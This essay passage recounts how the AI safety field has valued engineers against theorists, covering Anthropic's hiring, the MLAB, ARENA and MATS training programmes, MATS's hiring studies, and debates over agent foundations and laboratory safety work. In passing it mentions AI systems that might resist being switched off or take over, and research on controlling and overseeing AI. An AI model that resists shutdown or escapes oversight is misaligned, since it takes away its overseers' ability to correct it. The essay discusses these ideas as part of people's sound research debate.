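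A third reader was puzzled that there was any shortage, because most people at effective altruist gatherings in Boston and the Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones gave three reasons: many of these engineers didn't know that safety organisations wanted them, many lacked experience with numerical software or with systems that run across many computers, and Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers".

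This last answer makes it doubtful that the bar had fallen. A good programmer with no gift for proving theorems had little chance of joining Muehlhauser's team but a fair chance at Anthropic, while the reverse was true of an olympiad medallist who had never worked on a large program. Nobody in the thread tried to estimate which group was larger. The skills now required were easier to learn, though. Jones told a developer who knew almost nothing about machine learning that a few months of full-time study would probably be enough if the developer already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability.

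The test had a second half, which was to say what one thought about AI and the future. Jones wanted a nuanced and well-considered answer. A LessWrong reader objected that this selects people who talk impressively, and that the problem is worse than it looks. Other technology companies turn away applicants who speak well and program badly, so those applicants are still looking for work when a safety organisation interviews them. Now that Jones had published the question, they could rehearse an answer too. Jones replied that it was only a test for engineers to apply to themselves, and declined to discuss how Anthropic ran its interviews. (In the post he had called it a test that he gave to people he met.)

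Still, the question was a sign that skill alone might not be enough. A later guide, *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, warns that hiring managers don't care how good an engineer is if the engineer cares about none of the problems.

### Engineers and researchers at Anthropic

Jones knew that many engineers would expect a laboratory to treat them as inferiors. They pictured an organisation where researchers invent enjoyable prototypes and "toss them over the wall" for engineers to clean up. He thought this image led engineers to apply for research jobs instead of engineering ones, and to do worse because employers judged them on their weaker skills. If he was right, many engineers in 2021 still thought that research had higher standing than engineering.

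In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Jones said that Anthropic drew no hard line between research and engineering, because a prototype now required serious engineering from the beginning. He supported this with anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers had spent weeks studying how models learned and testing variations in their design, while one of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the code that lets programs on different computers call one another. Jones had never seen his colleagues more excited about a recruit than about an engineer who built computing clusters for universities as a hobby.

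Colleagues' excitement about the cluster-builder is the best evidence that they respected engineers, because they no longer needed to impress someone already hired. Author order is public credit that is hard to fake, but the paper reported a more capable model and was not about safety. The week of rewriting shows that researchers did engineers' chores, but that would also happen in a small company with a strict hierarchy and too few engineers. Jones was trying to recruit people who distrusted such claims, so he had a strong reason to choose his most encouraging stories.

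Jones gathered more systematic evidence by surveying Anthropic's technical staff, which then numbered 24. Twelve had doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Nobody had a doctorate in machine learning, although Anthropic had hired two people who did by the time Jones reported the result. Among the other twelve, computer science was the most common degree. One staff member had a GED, the American certificate for people who did not finish high school.

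Leike's path to DeepMind included a doctorate in machine learning, a requirement that would have excluded nearly all of these people. But half of Anthropic's technical staff have doctorates, so the company still hires academics. Physics has a reputation for mathematical brilliance, and a doctorate in it may have impressed people at Anthropic somewhat as a medal had once impressed people at MIRI. Physicists may also simply be good at experiments that use large amounts of computing. Jones thought Anthropic too unusual for its figures to describe the wider field, but believed they reflected the field's move towards empirical work.

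### Later appeals

In a note added to Olsson's guide in February 2022, 80,000 Hours cited Jones and said the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018. It also said people needed less knowledge of AI safety to enter the field than the guide implied.

In November 2022 a member of Ought, which built an AI research assistant called Elicit, borrowed Jones's title and extended his argument to "great product builders", including designers, web developers and product managers. The post argued that safety researchers now had definite ideas about how to build AI more safely, and needed people to turn those ideas into products. One of Ought's ideas was to break a hard question into small steps that a person could inspect. Somebody had to design a display that made thousands of these steps readable, and decide when to show users a short answer and when to show them how the system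 had reached it. The post called interface design an alignment problem that was more neglected than most.

This may well be true of Ought's approach, which depended on people being able to follow a machine's reasoning. But the series of appeals becomes weaker evidence of prestige as it grows, because recruiters who have seen one post succeed by calling for great engineers will naturally call for great designers next, whether or not anyone has begun to admire designers.

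### Separate and shared titles

Google later merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. A list of the combined company's vacancies puts research engineers under "Engineering" and research scientists under "Research". In March 2026, the company advertised a single post, *Research Engineer, Response Quality/Hermes*, as "Research Scientist / Research Engineer". The advertisement shows that Google DeepMind would consider either kind of applicant for the same work, but the post is not in safety, and one advertisement can't show that the company has merged the two careers.

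Elon Musk has gone furthest in treating AI research as engineering. Ngo told Hsu that Musk does not really believe in the term "researcher" and regards everyone at his AI company, xAI, as an engineer, a view Ngo thought somewhat misguided. Ngo described OpenAI and Anthropic as extremely empirical too, because that approach had worked for them. He said an engineering outlook was built into both companies, even though Anthropic had a team doing more fundamental research on what happens inside neural networks. This is an impression from someone who prefers theory, but Ngo had worked at OpenAI and was not recruiting for it.

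Giving scientists and engineers the same title can remove an obstacle. If the person who left Google Brain had needed a scientist's title to lead a team, moving to a laboratory without such titles solved the problem. But a shared title can't determine whose ideas a team will follow. The DeepMind researcher who expected the same leaders to emerge under a single title was defending his employer, though Ziegler's account of OpenAI supports him. OpenAI put little weight on the distinction between scientists and engineers, and the scientists on its safety team still supplied the main ideas.

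The ranking also persists in career advice that doesn't use the old titles. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that strong software engineers could apply straight away to be research "contributors", and that people who could get into one of the ten best doctoral programmes in machine learning would be on track to become a "research lead". It describes people with very strong mathematics or theoretical computer science as a good fit for theoretical alignment research. The advice is about who is likely to succeed in each role rather than who deserves respect, but few readers will think a "contributor" is senior to a "research lead".

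The idea of a good scientist may have changed more. Chip Huyen, in *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, writes that scientists should be engineers "first and foremost", and that on some teams scientists and engineers both propose ideas and carry them out. On such a team, people must be able to build things for their ideas to be taken seriously. This benefits engineers with good ideas and scientists who can program. An engineer who only wants to build what others have thought of stays about where Ziegler was in 2018, doing interesting work with colleagues who listen, but following somebody else's research agenda.

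## Training programmes and the skills they select for

While Jones was appealing for engineers in November 2021, Redwood Research was choosing people to train. In January 2022 it held the first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley with Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Their announcement, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, offered about 20 "technically talented effective altruists" three weeks of teaching with all expenses paid. Redwood later told rejected applicants that 500 people had applied. In the end, 28 took part.

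Buck Shlegeris, who had earlier chosen engineers for MIRI's workshops, designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the programming school App Academy. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (2022) describes the timetable. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day and also had lectures and reading. In the first week they built an image-recognition network layer by layer and wrote a small copy of PyTorch, including backpropagation, which calculates how much each of a network's numbers contributed to its error. In the second week they rebuilt two language models, BERT and GPT-2, and trained them further on new text. In the third they learned to split a model across several processors and to apply reinforcement learning to language models. An optional fourth week consisted of projects and conversations with alignment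 researchers.

Participants often loaded a published model's weights into code they had written themselves. They could then check their code immediately, because the copy would behave like the original only if the code was right. Shlegeris thought that people learned faster from small exercises like these than from reading papers or reproducing whole papers, as Ziegler had done at home.

Some participants were surprised that Redwood's course contained so little about alignment. Shlegeris replied that alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems for any other purpose, so people might as well learn them first and apply them to alignment later. He recommended the course even to people who intended to do theory. Redwood was putting engineering skills first and leaving the rest for later, as Muehlhauser had wanted to do with mathematical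 ability in 2012.

Applicants to Redwood's bootcamp filled in a form, took online tests and talked to someone at Redwood. They had to be strong programmers already, but needed only about a year of university-level applied mathematics. Redwood hired three of the 28 participants and three of the teaching assistants, and made an offer to one more participant, who declined. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not yet take a job, so Redwood made offers to a high proportion of those available. The bootcamp evidently also served as a long job interview. A second bootcamp, planned for about 40 people, followed in August.

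### ARENA and studying alone

Other organisers reused the curriculum. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised a two-week version for people who knew some Python and linear algebra but no machine learning. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is the version that has lasted. In a report on its second course, ARENA said it had combined Redwood's material with a deep-learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton, who had recently left OpenAI, and wanted participants to have at least 240 hours for study.

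ARENA now runs for four to five weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared research office. The first week, on the basics of neural networks, is optional. Applicants who pass an online coding test then have an interview. The programme has stayed small, with 27 participants in September 2025, 29 in January 2026, and 26 at its eighth course, from 25 May to 26 June 2026. ARENA reports that the last group rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10, but this rating doesn't show whether the course helped their careers.

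One goal of the second course was to help participants form their own views of the competing approaches to alignment. The four goals in ARENA's recent reports are to find good participants, teach them machine-learning skills, introduce them to the safety community and speed up their move into safety work. Participants may still form their own views, but ARENA no longer lists this among its criteria for success.

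People who could not get a place could follow a written guide. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), Charlie Rogers-Smith told beginners to learn Python and some basic mathematics, build a few neural networks, and then reproduce several important papers in a field they might join. He said that practising LeetCode problems, the short puzzles that technology companies set in interviews, would probably help them get into MLAB. Another guide from that year set out seven levels and estimated that they would take 700 to 1,400 hours in total. Original experiments came in the last level, after six levels of learning to read about, build and copy other people's work.

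### MATS

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22 as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. Its participants carry out a research project under an established researcher instead of doing exercises. In summer 2026, MATS offered them twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, with housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports 63 participants and 20 mentors. By 2026 the programme had grown to about 120 participants and 100 mentors.

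Attendance at seminars and discussion groups is usually highest at the start of a programme, when participants want to make friends, and falls as projects take up more of their time. When MATS once made seminars compulsory, participants rated them lower than later participants rated optional ones. Some participants stay for another four months. MATS found that 75% of the 36 who did so in 2024 published a paper, a forum post or code.

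A programme of ten or twelve weeks is too short to turn a beginner into a researcher. MATS said in 2024 that choosing people who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch. Its choice of applicants therefore matters at least as much as its teaching.

Until recently the mentors made that choice separately. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who answered 13 mentors' written questions in 2024 and got interviews with three of them, then accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions the applicant hadn't had time to answer. Some mentors also asked for a score on CodeSignal, a timed programming test. The applicant had just taken it for a job application to Anthropic, so the same test helped decide entry to both a laboratory and a training programme.

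In 2026 MATS moved to a central review. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of its application records, describes how this worked. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against written criteria. For empirical research the score was

0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

and technical skill was itself half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Mathematics therefore made up 7% of the total and the two kinds of engineering 28%. Research skill counted for more than all three together, but the formula multiplied it by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the mentors' work. An excellent pure mathematician would have lost a good deal there. About 800 people got through to the mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted.

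According to a summary of the same analysis, the skills mentors wanted varied by research area. Those working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skill, while those working on controlling and overseeing AI systems gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills.

The summary also casts doubt on the coding test. In three successive programmes, applicants with higher CodeSignal scores were considerably more likely to be admitted, but among those admitted, mentors rated the higher scorers no better than the rest. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. This may go too far, because mentors rated only the people they had admitted, and most of those could presumably program well. The test may still be useful for turning away weak programmers even if it can't rank strong ones.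 Still, the finding suggests that programmes had been choosing between applicants using small differences in coding speed that predicted little.

Completed applications to MATS rose from 1,184 for summer 2024 to about 2,200 for summer 2026, with a dip in between. MATS made offers to 126 applicants in 2026, or 5.7%. The available surveys suggest that most participants stay in the field. Of 72 people from the first four programmes who replied to a MATS survey in 2024, 49% were employed or interning in alignment and related work, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working to make AI more capable. But fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who had left the field had less reason to reply.

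### Theory's share of MATS

Applicants in 2026 could select several research tracks, so the columns below overlap.

| Stage, summer 2026 | Selected empirical research | Selected theory |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,683 | 687 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,592 | 600 |
| Reached the mentors | 638 | 229 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 147 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 107 | 36 |

Nearly a third of applicants were interested in theory, which is evidence against the idea that newcomers had stopped respecting it. These applicants were only slightly less likely than others to receive an offer (5.2% compared with 6.4%), and they received 36 of the 126 offers. But at least 17 of the 36 had also selected empirical research, and some of them probably went to mentors who run experiments, so the number of places for theory was probably well below 36.

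Prospective mentors for an earlier programme also worked mostly on empirical subjects. MATS classified 56 of its prospective mentors for winter 2024–25, about two-thirds, as working on interpretability, on overseeing and controlling AI systems, or on evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do. The remaining third worked on governance or in a track called "agency", apparently the closest to agent foundations. MATS changed its categories between the two programmes, so it is unclear from the figures whether theory's share was rising or falling, but it was small both times. The unsigned analysis gives the programme's full name as Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, which no longer includes the word "theory".

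### The studies of hiring needs

In May 2024 MATS published *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on 31 anonymous interviews that each lasted between half an hour and two hours. The interviewees included senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts. MATS summarised what they wanted by dividing researchers into three types.

Connectors form new research directions by linking theoretical ideas to experiments. MATS named Christiano and Shlegeris as examples. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Examples included Chris Olah and Ethan Perez, and MATS praised Perez for contributing to a wide range of projects. Amplifiers can do the research themselves but are most valuable for managing people and projects so that others produce more. MATS acknowledged that many experienced people fit more than one type.

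Iterators were the most wanted type almost everywhere. Safety teams at the large laboratories wanted them most because they had long lists of experiments to run, and wanted amplifiers next. Organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted iterators first and machine-learning engineers second. They had very little use for another connector, because most of them existed to pursue their founding connector's ideas. Organisations with ten to thirty staff put amplifiers ahead of iterators, since by about twenty people the founders could no longer manage everyone. Funders of independent researchers wanted proposals that followed a few established directions rather than many speculative new ones. University researchers also wanted iterators most, but valued connectors more than the laboratories did.

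When asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, one interviewee answered that many such people did not have very good ideas. One of the study's co-authors recalled that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors.

MATS said less about engineers as such, but reported that virtually every job at a large laboratory required very good software skills, because many developers would "risk drowning" in such a huge codebase. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the study still undervalued research engineers. The member said that the team could not have produced its recent large study of a model's inner workings without engineers who solved very hard problems, and that it most needed managers. The author replied that a research engineer was more or less an iterator, and that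 one manager made room for five to ten of them. If so, much of the demand for iterators was for engineers who could also decide what to try next.

The study mostly leaves out theorists, so it does not compare them with engineers. Connectors can usually design and run experiments. A footnote explains that jobs and funding were mainly for prosaic work, and that theorists who did anything else had few opportunities. This describes a bleak job market for agent foundations, but it does not show what people admired.

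MATS said that having a complete account of how advanced AI might lead to disaster seemed to be "high-status", although such accounts were very hard to get right. It also noticed that far more people were applying to training programmes as aspiring connectors than employers wanted to hire. Iterators had better job prospects, but many newcomers apparently still wanted to be the one who came up with the big idea.

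The best criticism came from a reader who compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation that already has a research direction rarely wants a second one, even if the field badly needs more. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founding new organisations, but it decided to favour iterators in selection, partly because they were easier to find and train. It still planned to give connectors time and good company, and warned against judging them by what they produced in a few months.

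MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews that also covered some policy organisations. MATS reported that technical teams still strongly preferred iterators, but that most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. Senior people who could supervise others were in shortest supply, and organisations with too few supervisors were hiring only people who needed almost no supervision. MATS thought research taste was the most essential skill for newcomers and the hardest to teach.

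The newer study also distinguishes two kinds of work at the large AI companies. Safety researchers try out new methods, while other engineers put those methods into products and must make harmful answers rarer without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The second job takes years of industrial experience, far more than a bootcamp graduate who can rebuild GPT-2 has, and companies usually give it to engineers they already employ.

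### Leads and contributors

Career guides had ranked empirical researchers in a similar way before MATS named its types. Rogers-Smith took his version almost word for word from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. In this version, research leads are valuable mainly for choosing and running good projects, and research contributors for carrying projects out quickly. An empirical lead needs strong research taste but only moderate programming skill, and for a contributor it is the other way round.

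The distinction between leads and contributors also applies to theory, but it matters little there because almost all theorists are leads. In May 2022 Shah and Rogers-Smith knew of only one organisation, Christiano's Alignment Research Center, that hired people to contribute to somebody else's theory. The growth of empirical work therefore created many jobs of a kind that theory had rarely offered, in which people could be useful without a research direction of their own but ranked below the leads.

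Rogers-Smith ranked leads above contributors, and believed most people agreed that anyone who could become a lead with good, original ideas should do so. For contributors, he quoted DeepMind's test of reproducing a paper. He thought a would-be lead should have a chance of getting into one of the twenty best doctoral programmes. He roughly estimated that this took a first-author workshop paper and another paper, as about third author, at a major conference.

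He added that nobody can fully separate the two roles, since a lead has to get experiments done and a contributor constantly makes small decisions about what to do next. A contributor could also become a lead. In April 2022 he could name ten people without doctorates who were working as leads and clearly deserved funding. Even so, an engineer who read the guide would learn that the field wanted engineers but most admired the people who told them what to build.

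### The charge of insularity

Critics say the programmes admit people to a small, closed world. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, argues that safety researchers have built their own alternative to academia, where young people can find training, money and an audience without ever facing outside scrutiny. A few donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of it. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funds MATS and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

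Redwood held its bootcamp in an office where people from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center also worked, and advertised the lunches there as a chance to make friends and connections. The shared office benefited newcomers, but it also meant that the same few people could teach beginners, hire them, fund them and tell them which problems were important.

Interpretability is the critics' main example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called enthusiasm for one branch of the field misguided and attributed that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complained that the new trainees ignored existing research and kept reinventing its methods. These criticisms could be right even though Hendrycks's own organisation competes for attention with the work he criticises and academics have an interest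 in being cited.

The system also seems to reward speed. In 2024 MATS suggested that, of two researchers with equally long careers and work of equal quality, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions was the better iterator. It also suggested that, of two people with the same score on a coding test, the faster one was better. These are sensible ways to find people who get through experiments quickly, but they would be poor ways to find a theorist like Garrabrant.

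One reader of the 2024 study worried that the hundredth person to join a popular line of research would find the easy discoveries gone. The author replied that the backlog was so large that each research programme could probably absorb more than a hundred iterators if it had enough managers. The author also compared the field to physics in the 1920s, when, in a remark credited to Paul Dirac, second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. The advice was meant only for the next few months. The evidence of a backlog came from employers describing experiments they already wanted to run, so it can't show whether those were the right experiments.

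Defenders of the closed world mostly argue that formal publication is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to publish first and invite criticism afterwards, but weaker reasons to hear criticism mainly from friends, since outsiders can read a forum post as quickly as insiders can.

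Alex Altair gave a more practical reason when he was choosing people for his own research team. He said that vetting a stranger takes work and that it is much easier to take someone he already knows. Altair is a theorist, so this preference is not limited to people who run experiments. Theorists may even have more reason for it, because a stranger's new idea about agency may take weeks to assess, while working code is easier to check.

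Employers told MATS much the same in 2025. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. They found university references nearly useless because professors call all their students brilliant. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* objected that people in the field keep asking each other how to hire and never ask people in mature industries how they solved the problem. The objection concerned jobs outside research, but both MATS studies also relied on people in or close to the field.

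A training programme can make the field slightly easier for unknown people to enter, because someone trusted can watch them work for a few months. According to the unsigned analysis, when alumni said in 2025 what MATS had done for them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

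## The dispute over whether theory is now undervalued

In December 2024 the alignment theorist John Wentworth published a post-mortem of his field on LessWrong. He argued that researchers choose problems on which progress is easy to show, and that newcomers and money follow them. In his view, the hardest problems, on which an able person may have nothing to show for years, gradually lose researchers. This is an example of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look.

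On this account, theory could lose its researchers through many sensible decisions, even if everybody still respected it. MATS, for example, favoured iterators partly for practical reasons.

Wentworth's argument explains how a field could abandon its hardest problems without anyone deciding to, but it can't show that those problems were worth working on. Researchers would also move towards the problems that yield progress if those were the ones that mattered. They normally move towards methods that work, and usually they should.

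One reader replied that theory was not undervalued, calling agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" until researchers began to experiment on real models, and said the field's biggest mistake was to wait so long to do so. The early arguments relied on rough analogies with evolution and on convenient assumptions, such as an AI with unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between its thinking and the world. The neural networks that succeeded in the 2010s had limited computing power, researchers could examine and alter their insides, and decision theory described their behaviour badly. Nobody could use even a correct theorem about ideal agents to make such a network safer.

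The reader admitted to having been slow to give up the approach, and suggested two reasons others had stuck with it. One was that speculating about ideal agents is more fun than the drudgery of running experiments. The other was that people who began to worry about AI because of game-theoretic arguments may not want to admit that the arguments were wrong.

The complaint about assumptions is only partly fair, because theorists have spent years trying to remove them. Logical induction describes reasoners that lack the time to work everything out, and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames don't assume a fixed boundary between the agent and the world. The complaint about usefulness is harder to answer, since "Logical Induction" describes its own algorithm as impractical.

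Another LessWrong user asked whether the critic and Wentworth meant the same thing by alignment. Experiments have clearly helped people stop today's models from insulting users. Wentworth was worried about machines that could easily outsmart everyone, and success with today's models may not carry over to such machines.

### Altair on mathematics and science

Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* explains why the field satisfies so few outsiders. Scientists look for theories that explain their observations and then test the predictions, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that don't have to describe anything real. Altair is trying to understand agents, which are a real phenomenon, using almost entirely mathematical methods, so a scientist wonders where the experiments are. A mathematician may wonder what the theorems are about, because researchers have not yet settled which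 mathematical objects correspond to agents.

Altair thinks experiments would give him information he doesn't need. A chemist in a world without laboratories could not work out the laws of matter, because everyday experience is compatible with too many possible laws. With AI, he says, people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules by which networks learn. They don't know what follows from them, such as what fraction of powerful systems will seek resources or resist being switched off because doing so serves almost any goal.

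Altair's best comparison is with computer science. A computation is the same whether a machine performs it with gears or transistors, so once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove things about it without studying the physical world. As far as Altair can tell, Alan Turing ran into no problems while writing his 1936 paper that an experiment would have solved. Researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have done any of this, because nothing in Archimedes' life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But Altair believes that today's researchers have seen enough agents to develop a theory of them.

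In a long reply under the essay, a critic disputes the comparison, arguing that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the majority that never did. Computation may likewise be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a simple formal definition. Altair can't assume that agency is another, since most intuitive ideas have proved hard to define this way.

The critic also says that Altair does have something to experiment on. Humans are fairly intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and so are current AI models, which are inexpensive to test. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust its predictions about the first dangerous machines. How far any real system behaves like an agent is also partly an empirical question.

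Someone else defended pure thought, which largely produced information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. They added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few enormous successes may justify many failures. The critic answered that scientists came to trust such theories only after checking them against observations and discarding the mistaken ones.

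The critic's point about humans and current models is the harder one for Altair to answer, because he wants his theorems to apply to real machines eventually. He wrote in the essay that existing models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand, but this argument becomes less convincing as AI systems act more like agents. He doesn't look down on experiments, and says that AI safety needs "a million different people doing a million different jobs". But he finds it awkward when people ask what experiments he plans to run, which suggests that many of them now see experiments as the normal way to do research.

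### Ngo's charge against safety engineering

Richard Ngo objects that the engineers made AI more capable in the name of making it safe. He was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, and took it up only in about 2024, after working at DeepMind and OpenAI. He now has an interest in praising theory, but he also criticises himself, saying in *What just happened?* that he joined OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power.

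Ngo's history begins with iterated amplification, the theoretical proposal that Paul Christiano favoured in about 2018. It relies on the idea that if an AI that imitates a person is safe, people can combine many such imitators into a more capable system that is still safe. Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had related proposals. According to Ngo, the three researchers' later engineering had little to do with these proposals. They trained models on human feedback, first on simple tasks and then on language. Christiano's argument depended on imitation being safe, but they added reinforcement learning because it made the models perform better. Ngo thinks someone with unusual foresight who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same.

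The work led towards ChatGPT. OpenAI's InstructGPT used human feedback to train a language model to follow instructions, and WebGPT let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers a colleague arguing that WebGPT was alignment research because models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. One member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's release in 2022 brought many billions of dollars into AI.

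Ngo tells similar stories about the other two laboratories. DeepMind's senior scientists had strong views about which algorithms would matter and paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models, which relied more on engineering. A DeepMind team working directly on human-level AI consisted mostly of research engineers because few research scientists wanted to join. Irving then came from OpenAI, helped start DeepMind's first large language model, and led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo objects that Anthropic was building the assistant to have something to align.

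Ngo believes that Christiano's thoughtfulness and successful predictions about AI made people trust OpenAI's research and strategy. If so, engineers did not simply displace theorists, because some of the engineers' standing came from a theorist's reputation.

### How well the charge holds up

Christiano has argued that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT, since OpenAI could have got a similar effect by training the model to copy good conversations. Ngo responded by citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a model with 175 billion that had learned only by copying examples. Beth Barnes pointed out that the comparison probably overstates InstructGPT's advantage, because it had been trained on the judgements of the people who compared the models. Ngo later conceded that this might make the effect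 much smaller, but he still thought it suspicious that Christiano had left the result out.

Another defence, made by some safety researchers, was that early progress would prevent a more dangerous jump later by using up the "overhang", a stock of unused computing power or easy improvements that someone could suddenly exploit. Ngo complains that people used arguments like this to justify speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, always assuming that some other ingredient would hold progress back.

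A commenter thought that *What just happened?* had misunderstood the argument for moving early. Early progress does bring dangerous AI sooner, but less computing power is available when it arrives. Each further improvement then takes longer, so people have more months to study systems that are close to dangerous. This is a coherent reason to move early, but it fails if impressive early systems attract so much investment that computing power grows faster too, a possibility the commenter acknowledged.

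Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he is more confident that people who set out to advance safety faster than capability, and then did the opposite, should have been criticised. He blames the lack of criticism on a habit of assuming good faith and a fear of criticising powerful people. He could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from the time Christiano worked there. Ngo did no better himself, and once strongly downvoted a post that questioned the community's silence about AI companies.

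Some of the evidence supports him. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team said that the post described many of the dynamics correctly, and recalled telling colleagues at the time that the safety case for WebGPT was obviously poor. *Safetywashing* reported that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with general capability, which means a laboratory could improve its score on those benchmarks just by building a better model.

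Other evidence made Ngo less sure. He had claimed that Dario Amodei was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describes how models improve with size, but he withdrew the claim after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months. He also learned that Yudkowsky had praised one of OpenAI's papers on human feedback because it measured how its method broke down when pushed too hard. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet. Yudkowsky's praise also shows that a leading theorist could admire an experiment that tested something he cared about.

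### A defence from Anthropic

Sam Marks gave the fullest defence of laboratory work. He leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. He thought Ngo's advice would produce bad science, because questions about safety and capability overlap and a researcher who avoids one kind can't properly study the other. He also thought it sensible to test human feedback before more elaborate methods, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the added complexity had helped. He doubted that anyone could recognise deep progress by argument alone, and saw practical applications as a good way to find out which insights were real.

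Marks said that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, and that he ought to change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had considered their harms and not their benefits. He argued that today's AI systems do far less damage than they could, and that they write out much of their reasoning in words people can read. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck.

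They also disagreed about the plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Marks thinks the plan has some chance of working, and that small improvements to current models are therefore valuable. Ngo replied that nobody has a reliable measure of how close a system is to taking over, so a company could keep believing the plan was working until it failed.

Marks compared his position to that of a weapons engineer who improves targeting to spare civilians, knowing that the army will also fight better, and Ngo liked the comparison. Marks agreed that helping a favourite company build AI faster was very unlikely to be anyone's best way to do good. He listed better places to work, including the evaluation group METR, Redwood Research and the British and American governments' AI institutes. None of them works mainly on agent foundations, so a person can accept much of Ngo's criticism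 of the laboratories and still prefer experiments.

Ngo admires some experimental research, including Chris Olah's early work on the insides of neural networks, and studies of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. He opposes research that tests only whether a method works in the short term. He also thinks Christiano overlooked a possible use for theory. In arguing for prosaic alignment, Christiano contrasted it with MIRI's hope of understanding intelligence much more deeply. Ngo hopes that such an understanding could help align neural networks that engineers had built without it.

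### Doubts about the theorists

Ngo blames Open Philanthropy for giving MIRI so little in its early grants. Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory influenced the early LessWrong community, replied that MIRI's strategy had also been bad. For years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, a plan that LessWrong readers had criticised in 2012. He argued that more money in 2016 would have paid for an attempt at that plan.

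Dai cited the plan MIRI stated around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction until much later, and what a former employee had told him. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully. It began with theory, so a team that never solved the theory would never build the AI. This is a good defence of what MIRI did but a weaker one of its judgement, since the plan was safe largely because its first step was so hard.

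A former MIRI employee raised the further difficulty that if theory produces insights as powerful as Ngo hopes, those insights may also help people build more capable AI. MIRI took this possibility seriously enough to keep its research private. Ngo said he had some intuitions about why agent foundations would help safety more than capability, but admitted a gap in his argument.

The most telling doubts came from someone who had helped create the subject and had supplied the main result behind a paper on cooperation between programs. The result concerns two programs playing a game in which each gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each can read the other's code, and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. The programs do cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If a proof existed that both cooperate, each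 program would find it and cooperate, which would make the claim true. The logician Martin Löb proved that whenever a formal system can prove that a claim would be true if it were provable, it can prove the claim itself. A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists, and each program cooperates when it finds that proof.

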